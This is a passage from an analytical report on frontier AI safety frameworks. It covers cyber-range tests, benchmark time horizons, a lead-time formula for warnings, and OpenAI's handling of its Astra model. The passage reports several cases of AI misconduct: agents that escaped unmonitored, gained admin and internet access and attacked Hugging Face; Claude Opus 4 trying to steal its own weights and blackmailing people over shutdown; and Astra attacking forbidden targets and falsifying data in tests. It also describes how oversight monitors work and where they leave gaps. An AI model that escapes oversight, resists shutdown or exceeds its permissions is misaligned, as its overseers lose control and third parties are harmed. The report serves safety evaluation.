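The range also leaves out advantages that criminals have in real attacks. They can look for the weakest of thousands of companies, try again after a failure, and step in when the model gets stuck. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic investigated. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in one month and demand up to $500,000 for it. In a spying campaign that Anthropic reported that November, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work.

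Both cases happened before any model had completed AISI's range, so a threshold set at full completion would have missed them. Whether these misses count as failures depends on how much harm the threshold is meant to prevent. If all 17 organisations had paid the highest demand, the total would have been $8.5 million, far below the $1 billion in California's SB 53. The harm from the spying is harder to estimate in dollars. Both accounts come from a company describing misuse it detected, so they don't show how much it missed.

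Unlike the range, the break-in at Hugging Face involved a real organisation with its own security team. It shows that defenders matter and that they don't always prevent the first loss, but one incident isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

Finishing the range shows that a model can take over a weakly defended network. This is good evidence for a modest threshold, where a reasonable response would be to check who gets access to the model. The same result can't support a threshold that requires halting development, because damage at that level depends on beating defences that the range leaves out.

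AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and staff who respond to attacks as they happen, partly because undefended ranges will soon be so easy that they can't distinguish between the strongest models. Running the same attack with and without the defences would be especially useful. If a model finished six runs in ten without defenders and one in ten with them, evaluators would know how far to discount results from undefended ranges. Karnofsky's test on partners who agree to be attacked would then check whether the simulated defenders were realistic.

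### Benchmark hours and working hours

Companies can check their tests of AI research ability against real work because their own staff do AI research, whereas they can't observe a biological attack to check their tests for that risk. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to review its researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and assesses whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excludes cases where the outcome is unclear.

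The futurist Ramez Naam compared these records with time horizons. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculated that from January to July 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time, without help, on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. The benchmark estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four hours. In November he updated the comparison in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using newer data from OpenAI and a similar chart from Google. The last two benchmark estimates below come from his ratios.

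| Records | Task length at 80% success | Estimate from benchmarks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January to July 2026 | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 16 |
| OpenAI, published in November | 16 minutes, after Naam's adjustments | About 9 hours | 33 |
| Google | 9 minutes | About 6 hours | 41 |

Naam concedes that the tasks are not directly comparable, and several differences inflate his ratios. He extrapolates the benchmark column beyond anything METR has measured, using a rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's own estimate for Claude Mythos Preview at 80% success was about three hours, or 12 times OpenAI's 15 minutes.

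The two sides also time people differently. METR notes that top engineers, such as AI company staff, would finish its tasks faster than the professionals it hired. Naam cites estimates that an expert in the exact field might be up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold difference applied, his November ratios would shrink to between three and four.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. In OpenAI's September data, agents succeeded on only 86% of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. Some short tasks fail because the request was vague or a tool broke, and these failures keep the success rate close to 80% however capable the model is. Naam's November figure is meant to correct for this. At a 50% success rate, the gap looks smaller. METR's minimum of 16 hours for Mythos Preview is four to eight times as long as the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's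 agents completed unaided almost half the time in October. This comparison is also rough, because the models come from different companies.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in that choice, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). The record understates progress if researchers delegate harder work as models improve, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. Naam is still right that benchmark hours exaggerate what agents do alone inside these companies, but it is unclear by how much, so a figure of 33 shouldn't be used to move a threshold.

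#### Will real work catch up?

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's case with that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where people can check answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice. In those fields, AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. If he is right, a benchmark horizon is a sign of what agents will soon do at work.

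OpenAI's records by type of task give him mixed support. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 58% for analysis, 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Agents did worst on that software, even though people can check it by running it. Some work that looked finished contained mistakes that took people a long time to correct.

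How often a model succeeds without help may be the wrong thing to measure, since thresholds for AI research mostly concern how fast the whole company makes progress. An agent that needs correcting can still save a researcher a day of work. In OpenAI's September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. The main finding also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind found in benchmarks. Naam and METR could therefore both be right if models are improving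 twice as fast on well-specified tasks and more slowly on everything else.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle this question from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the cuts, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

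#### Asking the staff

Staff surveys give much larger numbers. Anthropic employees who used its strongest internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, while the company's measured progress had not quite doubled. Waiting for experiments could explain part of the difference, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for results. People are also poor judges of their own speed. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

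OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather have its latest internal model or a mid-career human engineer together with a model from 2024. Infobae reports that 27 chose the latest model. The question closely matches the standard of a "mid-career research engineer assistant" in OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that the model had reached High, but the choice was hypothetical, and agents at the same company were failing at three quarters of one kind of engineering work.

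The measurements can show whether a developer has crossed some thresholds but not others. METR's whole range is well below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical criterion, so the evidence is good enough to conclude that Anthropic had not reached that pace. It can't settle whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold of a factor of two, which is in the middle of the range. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

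A randomised trial inside a company would help more than another survey, and it would measure what a model adds to real research, which neither a benchmark nor a log of finished tasks can do. An outside evaluator could draw up matched research projects, assign half to teams using the newest internal model and half to teams using one from a year earlier, then compare how long each team took and how good the results were. Repeating some projects every few months would remove the problem of researchers changing what they delegate. However, companies would have to withhold their best tool from some staff, which would slow their progress, and small projects wouldn't capture the delays that large ones face while waiting for computing power.

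## Does the warning come early enough?

An accurate test is of little use if its result arrives after the dangerous model exists. The lead time between a usable warning and the model's completion must be longer than the slowest safeguard takes to build. If better protection for a model's weights takes a year and the warning comes ten months ahead, the developer will have a dangerous model it can't protect for two months, unless it pauses development.

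### A formula for lead time

An alert level buys time because models take a while to improve from that level to the dangerous one. If ability doubles at a steady rate, a developer can calculate the shortest warning it might get:

Worst-case warning = T × log2(D / (A × G)) − I

D is the dangerous level and A is the alert level, measured on the same scale, such as time horizon. T is the doubling time. G is the hidden gain, the factor by which a model's real ability exceeds its test score because testers did not bring all of it out. The logarithm gives the number of doublings left between the alert level and the dangerous level. I, the interval between tests, is subtracted because a model may pass the alert level the day after a test, and nobody will notice until the next one.

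Suppose a developer sets its alert at a time horizon of 4 hours, expects danger at 16 hours and tests every three months. These levels are illustrative, since nobody has shown that a 16-hour horizon is dangerous. Going from 4 hours to 16 takes two doublings, or eight months if each doubling takes four months. Subtracting the three months between tests leaves five months of warning.

If better elicitation would have doubled the score, a model that scores 4 hours can actually do 8-hour tasks. That leaves only one doubling before the threshold and cuts the warning to one month. With a doubling time of 89 days, the last doubling takes slightly less time than the gap between tests, so the developer may get no warning.

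If ability doubles every four months, testing monthly instead of quarterly would add two months of warning, and eliminating the hidden gain would add four. The developer could also lower the alert level. To get six months of warning despite a twofold hidden gain, it would have to set the alert at about 1.7 hours, or about 21 minutes if ability doubled every two months. An alert that low goes off for models that are far from dangerous, so the developer has to put safeguards in place long before it needs them.

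The formula assumes smooth progress, but progress comes in steps as developers produce new models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. METR then measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A developer using the example's levels would have reached the alert level in November 2025 and had a dangerous model by April 2026, less than five months later. With steady four-month doublings, going from 5 hours to 16 would have taken almost seven months. The comparison is rough, because METR's tasks barely measure horizons this long.

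### How fast models improve

The doubling time depends on which models the calculation includes. In January 2026, METR put it at 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, using the results available in August 2025.

Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. In May 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Newsroom America reports four months for METR's original chart. The institute also found that models were ahead of its earlier trend on its own cyber tasks. The average number of steps completed on its 32-step cyber range doubled in the five months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, but the steps differ in difficulty, so this doesn't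 mean that ability doubled.

ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every alternative treatment of the human completion times. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in those times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error cancels out if a developer sets both its levels by comparing models' scores, but not if the dangerous level comes from a threat model, such as an attack that takes a skilled person 16 hours. Underestimating horizons by a factor of 2.3 would then have the same effect as a hidden gain and cut the five months in the example to less than a week.

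Naam argues that agents' performance on real work improves much more slowly than their benchmark results. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would predict. OpenAI reports faster growth at lower success rates. Between March and October, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which implies a doubling time of under seven months at those success rates, provided researchers didn't start choosing easier tasks.

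Nobody has a doubling time to put into the formula for work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, in the harder tests that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November. A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

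#### When the pace itself changes

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays the same during the warning period. METR's review of Anthropic casts doubt on this. METR concluded that the company's recent pace of progress was roughly double its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the reviewers. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. thezvi quotes the reviewers' finding that no significant bottleneck was likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but they changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more data.

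Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower estimate that METR gets when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The table applies these rates to the example, with an alert at 4 hours, danger at 16 hours and tests every three months. The last row is a very rough conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using Naam's rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five points. Anthropic's earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so at 1.9 times that pace its models' time horizon would double about six times a year.

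| Rate of progress | Doubling time | Warning with no hidden gain | Warning with a twofold hidden gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical trend, from Greenblatt | 210 days | 10.8 months | 3.9 months |
| 2025, from Greenblatt | 135 days | 5.9 months | 1.4 months |
| Later readings | 4 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| METR, January 2026 | 89 days | 2.8 months | None |
| Anthropic's pace in METR's review | About 2 months | 1 month | None |

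A developer that set its alert level while the historical trend held would have expected almost four months of warning, even with a hidden gain. At any of the more recent rates, the same alert level gives six weeks or less.

### Two alerts in practice

In March 2025, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its alert level for cyberattacks. Google wrote in the model's safety documentation that revisions "in the next few months" might reach the critical level (quoted in Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). Google said it had accelerated its work on safeguards and was putting a response plan in place, the kind of preparation an alert level is meant to prompt.

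Models did not reach the critical level that quickly. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the same alert level but not the critical one. The alert may have given the company plenty of lead time, or it may have been set so low that it went off long before it was needed. Another possibility is that the later tests failed to draw out the model's full ability.

OpenAI had less time, just under seven months. On 5 February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model in cybersecurity as a precaution, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. High is a threshold with its own safeguards, but reaching it also warned that Critical might be next.

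The usable warning was probably shorter. In early August, OpenAI first disclosed that Astra might be Critical, less than four weeks before it declared that the model was. By then another internal model had helped break into Hugging Face, five months after the first High declaration. For both declarations, the models may also have gained the ability before OpenAI judged that they had.

### Forecasts as a substitute for alerts

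Instead of waiting for an alert, a company could ask experts when the dangerous ability will arrive. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but further testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

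A company that had planned its biological safeguards around the expert forecast would have been at least five years late for this milestone. But the milestone was a written test, and a model can pass it without being dangerous. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with access to o3 and similar models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without them. The experts' large error about the test doesn't show that they were equally wrong about the danger.

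Forecasts of software ability have been too low as well. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. In May, METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was already above 15 hours.

Greenblatt's forecasts have been both too high and too low. Before 2025 he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant 8-hour time horizons by August 2025, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate. For 2026, according to thezvi, he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, but METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about 2.

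Forecasts are still useful for deciding which safeguards to start first. But with a four-month doubling time, underestimating a model's ability by half means being four months late, which is most of the warning time in the worked example.

### Buffers and test intervals

Anthropic's first policy was designed to guarantee some lead time, with a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and a trigger about sixfold below the level of concern. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one test and its effective compute grows almost fourfold before the next, which still leaves it a factor of about 1.5 below the level of concern.

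How long that margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic has since given an example of a normal year in which effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a 1.5-fold increase takes a little over two months, and at twice that pace it takes about one month. That leaves little time to build a safeguard, though the developer would have longer if the test happened to flag the model earlier.

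Tests triggered by increases in compute come more often when progress speeds up, which is a clear advantage over tests on a fixed schedule. A fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months at Anthropic's normal pace and less than four months at double that pace. But a company has to estimate how much extra compute its better methods are equivalent to, and an error of 1.5-fold would use up the whole margin. The policy also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools, and a later version extended that interval to six months.

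#### What the current policies keep

Anthropic's 2026 policy relies on regular risk reports, published every three to six months according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The policy's threshold for AI research lets the company act on a forecast, but the entry-level threshold that gave an earlier warning is gone. Google DeepMind has alert levels below its critical levels, while OpenAI has no formal alert below High.

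Anthropic's old warning threshold for AI research had failed well before the company removed it. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated the tests meant to detect when a model crossed it, and Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In METR's view, Anthropic's case also overlooked a possible earlier acceleration of its research.

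Periodic reports add further delay. Anthropic's report of 14 August covered events only up to 15 July. thezvi (2026) remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. METR's finding that the July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold came on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, which is almost a full doubling at the four-month rate. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had by then finished training three newer, unreleased models, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October.

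The public also had less warning than the company. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in private that AI's speed-up was below twofold. The private version of the August report put the speed-up just under twofold but called it "plausible" that the company had exceeded that figure. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In the same article, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledges that outsiders struggle to judge the pace well because most research happens inside the companies.

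### Watching for the parts of a dangerous ability

A developer can also look for the skills that a dangerous ability depends on. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) calls these "but for" skills, because the dangerous action would be impossible without them. For example, a model can't guide a novice through laboratory work unless it can recognise the novice's mistakes, so recognising mistakes would be a precursor. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes ordering these skills from basic abilities to ones close to catastrophe, and attaching safeguards and other responses to points along the way.

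Apollo Research also proposes that developers tell government AI safety institutes about a precursor as soon as they find it, before they release the model. The institutes would warn each other if the recipient could keep the information secure. Developers would agree on a common list of precursors, at first through the Frontier Model Forum. A company could then learn that a competitor's model had acquired a skill that its own models might soon have.

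In the formula, a precursor is a lower alert level, but unlike a 4-hour time horizon, it has a stated connection to a particular harm. That advantage depends on the precursor being necessary for the harm. If an attacker can make up for a missing skill by hiring a person or using another tool, the danger can arrive before the precursor does. Models may also gain several precursors at once, leaving little time between the first warning and the last. Apollo Research gives a rationale for the method and an illustrative ordering for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, but does not measure how far apart the steps are.

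In OpenAI's July incident, the agents first wrote a note to one another and first gained access to the internet weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Either event could have counted as a precursor to an escape, and an agreed list of precursors might have helped OpenAI's leaders recognise these events as warnings.

### Gains after release and use before it

A released model can become more capable without further training, because customers find better prompts, tools and ways of combining many copies. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. If a model's time horizon grew by the same factor, a model at the 4-hour alert level would pass 16 hours. A benchmark score and a time horizon aren't interchangeable, so this shows only that one change in set-up could use up an entire margin.

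Developers need to repeat their tests when a model's tools improve, as well as when they train a new model. How much they can do after a late warning depends on how they released the model. If customers reach it through the developer's servers, the developer can add filters or restrict access. If anyone can download the weights, copies will remain in circulation whatever the new test shows.

Some dangers begin before release. A terrorist can't use a model until its developer releases it or someone steals it, but a model can speed up AI research as soon as staff start using it. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at the company's list prices, up 62% from September. Anthropic staff reported twice the productivity gain from the company's strongest internal model that they had reported from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.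 Even if the size of the gain is doubtful, the reports suggest that staff are getting more help from unreleased models than from those the public can test.

METR measures public models for its time-horizon chart, so outsiders who rely on it see each advance late. thezvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no other change in pace. The acceleration became clear only once METR included the internal models. For a trigger on AI research, the warning has to come before a company's own staff can use the model, so tests have to take place during training.

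A developer can also gain time by starting training later. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would postpone pretraining its latest model from November to January. That delay of at least six weeks would extend the warning in the worked example from one month to two and a half. But Amodei estimates that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reports, so if the leader waits, a competitor may reach the dangerous level first. The leader also has only its own tests to go by, while companies behind it can learn from its alerts which abilities to expect next.

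## Do the safeguards that a trigger calls for exist?

Early warning helps only if the developer knows how to build the safeguards the trigger calls for. Current frameworks call on developers to stop users from misusing a dangerous model, stop thieves from copying its weights, and have good reason to believe that the model won't act against its developer's wishes. Companies have made the most progress against misuse. Securing the weights against criminals seems achievable, but securing them against a determined state may not be. Methods for showing that a model won't act against its developer's wishes are the least developed, and one of the main ones became less reliable in 2026.

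### Stopping misuse

According to OpenAI, a company can argue that malicious users won't cause severe harm because the model resists attempts to extract dangerous help, because monitoring catches them before they do too much damage, or because only trustworthy people have access.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has safeguards of all three types. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, picks out messages about biology or hacking and passes them to a slower model that blocks dangerous answers. Other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and pause an answer that looks likely to become harmful. OpenAI also bans some users and gives vetted ones more freedom.

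Refusals have improved quickly. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. The 91.5% figure covers only the model's own refusals, and a real attacker would also have to get past the classifiers.

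A single safeguard failure matters more for some hazards than for others. In biology, OpenAI worries less about one dangerous answer getting through, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. This argument is weaker for hacking, where one working attack on a widely used program could do great damage.

Filters strict enough to stop attackers also hinder defenders. Security staff sometimes write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real, to decide which flaws to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such requests with ordinary access and 92% through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. Protection against misuse therefore depends partly on OpenAI approving the right people and on nobody taking over their accounts.

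### Protecting the weights

Filters and refusals work as safeguards only while the developer controls the model's weights. A developer can't recall weights once it publishes them, so a trigger for an open-weight model has to take effect before publication. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, which is why frameworks require stricter security for more dangerous models.

In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter writes that many of these requirements draw on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Painter is METR's policy director and has helped companies write their frameworks. The scale's lower levels correspond to normal commercial practice for online software. Security level 3 should deter hacking groups without state backing, and levels 4 and 5 are for defence against states.

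A state can recruit or threaten employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about. A company at the highest level would need to keep its weights safe even after some of these methods had worked. It would have to give very few people and machines access to the weights, although researchers work with them every day and every customer's request passes through them. Painter says people disagree about whether a company can hold out against a state, and for how long.

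Cost is another difficulty. A company with fewer than 30 employees can reach the frontier of AI research, and someone told Painter that meeting the security requirements might mean taking the whole team off research. He hopes that security specialists can make strong protection much cheaper for small companies.

Painter also expects some companies to have a dangerous model before their security is ready. If competitors' progress pushes such a company to continue, he wants it to admit that it is no longer managing the risk adequately, as METR's original proposal required. He still credits conditional commitments with getting companies to hire security staff they would not otherwise have hired.

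Outsiders find it hard to tell what level of security a company has reached. OpenAI requires its own "High standard" of security for High models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that nobody can work out a level of security from the general principles in that standard. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened access to them and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It didn't say in its August announcements which attackers these measures would stop.

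The agents in the July break-in were already running inside OpenAI when they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Security designed to keep thieves out of a company does little to stop a model running inside it, so protecting the weights now depends partly on how the model behaves.

### Assurance about the model itself

OpenAI's framework gives five possible reasons to trust that a model won't cause severe harm on its own:

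- It can't act independently for long enough.
- It applies human values reliably, even in unfamiliar situations.
- It follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People or other AI systems would detect and stop a harmful action.
- Its permissions and surroundings leave it no way to carry one out.

Models lose the first of these protections, their inability to cause harm, as they improve. In February 2025, Painter expected that companies would have to switch from arguing that their models were incapable of harm to arguing that their controls worked. He worried that they would switch too slowly and make half-hearted claims of inability in the meantime.

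*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes two problems with training. Developers can reward a model for good behaviour, but it may behave differently in situations that training did not cover. In July, for example, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking into other organisations' computers. Developers can also choose training text that encourages good values, but later training on very hard tasks can teach a model to bend those values to reach its goal.

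Nobody has a satisfactory theory of which lessons from training will carry over to new situations. Pachocki therefore thinks that being able to check a model's alignment is arguably more important than how the model is trained. OpenAI has mainly relied on monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. Pachocki concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer".

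### The first crossings

#### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

After its precautionary declaration for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Newman and colleagues report that these covered theft of the weights and universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request. Stopping universal jailbreaks matters most for preventing weapons development, since an attacker needs answers to many questions.

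Anthropic had also reported that in tests Opus 4 sometimes tried to steal its own weights or blackmailed people it believed were trying to shut it down. The company judged that this was not a major new risk. Because the trigger concerned weapons, it called for protection against misuse by users and theft of the model, but not for new assurance about the model's own behavior. Newman and colleagues accepted that the safeguards were worthwhile but objected to companies alone deciding what is "safe enough".

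#### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI first applied its High level for biology to ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can operate a computer. The framework required High-standard security, and safeguards against misuse before release. The company had already described plans in June for stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

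Later models received the same High rating, but their safeguards did not improve steadily. In OpenAI's tests of refusals to severe biological requests, GPT-5.5 scored 0.958 out of 1 for safe answers, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.943 and Astra 0.998.

The abilities that the filters restrict also grew. Astra scored 57.8% on a virology troubleshooting test, the highest score that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had recorded. Virologists had averaged 22.1%. However, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows that a high score doesn't translate directly into help for a novice.

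#### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

For its first High model in cybersecurity, OpenAI needed security that met its High standard, misuse safeguards for release, and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. It relied on trained refusals, classifiers and investigations of suspicious accounts, and has strengthened these with each later release. It left out the misalignment safeguards, saying the model lacked long-range autonomy.

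In its framework's entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI also lists a possible response, which is to require a report on a model's misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category. This doesn't settle the dispute, because it could apply to any High model or only to a High model that is also autonomous, but a cautious company would have written the report.

Five months later, OpenAI had monitoring for its internal coding agents and the training runs it considered most dangerous, but not for every run in which a model used tools. The Next Web reports that the model that escaped in July was not being monitored. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face about a week after it happened. The agents had reportedly worked on their own for days. Fortune (2026) noted in July that this would seem to meet the standard of autonomy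 that OpenAI had found missing in February. The attack shows that OpenAI had not extended the safeguard to models that needed it, but it doesn't prove OpenAI wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the agents used newer models.

### Astra reaches Critical

#### What OpenAI found

The Critical rating rests mainly on OpenAI's own tests. In one, experts gave Astra a goal and watched for safety but offered no ideas. Astra broke through a web browser's defences in 29 hours, though the experts later found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

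Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" but doesn't specify how hardened they must be. Given this ambiguity, OpenAI's rating errs towards caution.

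#### What the framework required

The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Those safeguards had to be in place during development. OpenAI had not specified that standard in April 2025, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

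Astra arrived before the update. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in the model. The next day it said it was pausing any work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements, and monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework used the word "halt".

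On 18 August, OpenAI described the new safeguards in more detail. Classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who should pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly from the internet and from each other.

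Some training and testing of Astra continued under these rules, while many other tasks remained on hold. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had held back. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September and began a broad release two days later, with cyber filters in place. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

#### Whether the staged release met the requirement

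On a lenient reading, OpenAI complied with its framework. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had specified and largely introduced them before it formally declared Astra Critical. Before that declaration, it had only been unable to rule out that Astra was Critical. When a model only seems likely to cross a threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to begin work on safeguards, and OpenAI had done so.

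A stricter reading is less favorable to OpenAI. The company treats models as High in biology when it can't rule out the danger, and the same caution in August would have meant halting work on Astra. The framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI *forecasts* will become Critical, so the company should have prepared them before the test results came in. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework, but it had not yet done so when it applied the old definition to Astra two weeks later.

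The central requirement, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, is the hardest to check. After reading an internal report, OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards met this requirement. The public received a summary of the report. OpenAI has published a list of the measures it took for Astra, but the list covers one model, and outsiders can't use it as a standard for judging the next.

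Some limits of the safeguards are public. The new monitor runs while Astra works, so a harmful action can occur before the monitor steps in. For some kinds of request, it can send an alert but can't stop the task. It can also interrupt harmless work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these interruptions may affect tasks unrelated to security.

#### What outside testers found

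OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark in use during the July attack, and placed a tempting but forbidden target near each task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the forbidden target in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

The AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a different simulation. Its testers gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning whether an action was allowed and then went ahead anyway. The institute doesn't know how much Astra's suspicion that the targets were simulated contributed to this behavior.

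The two results are compatible, because a model can respect limits in one situation and ignore them in another. A perfect score on a company's own test is therefore weak evidence. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, Astra remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment.

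### Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1

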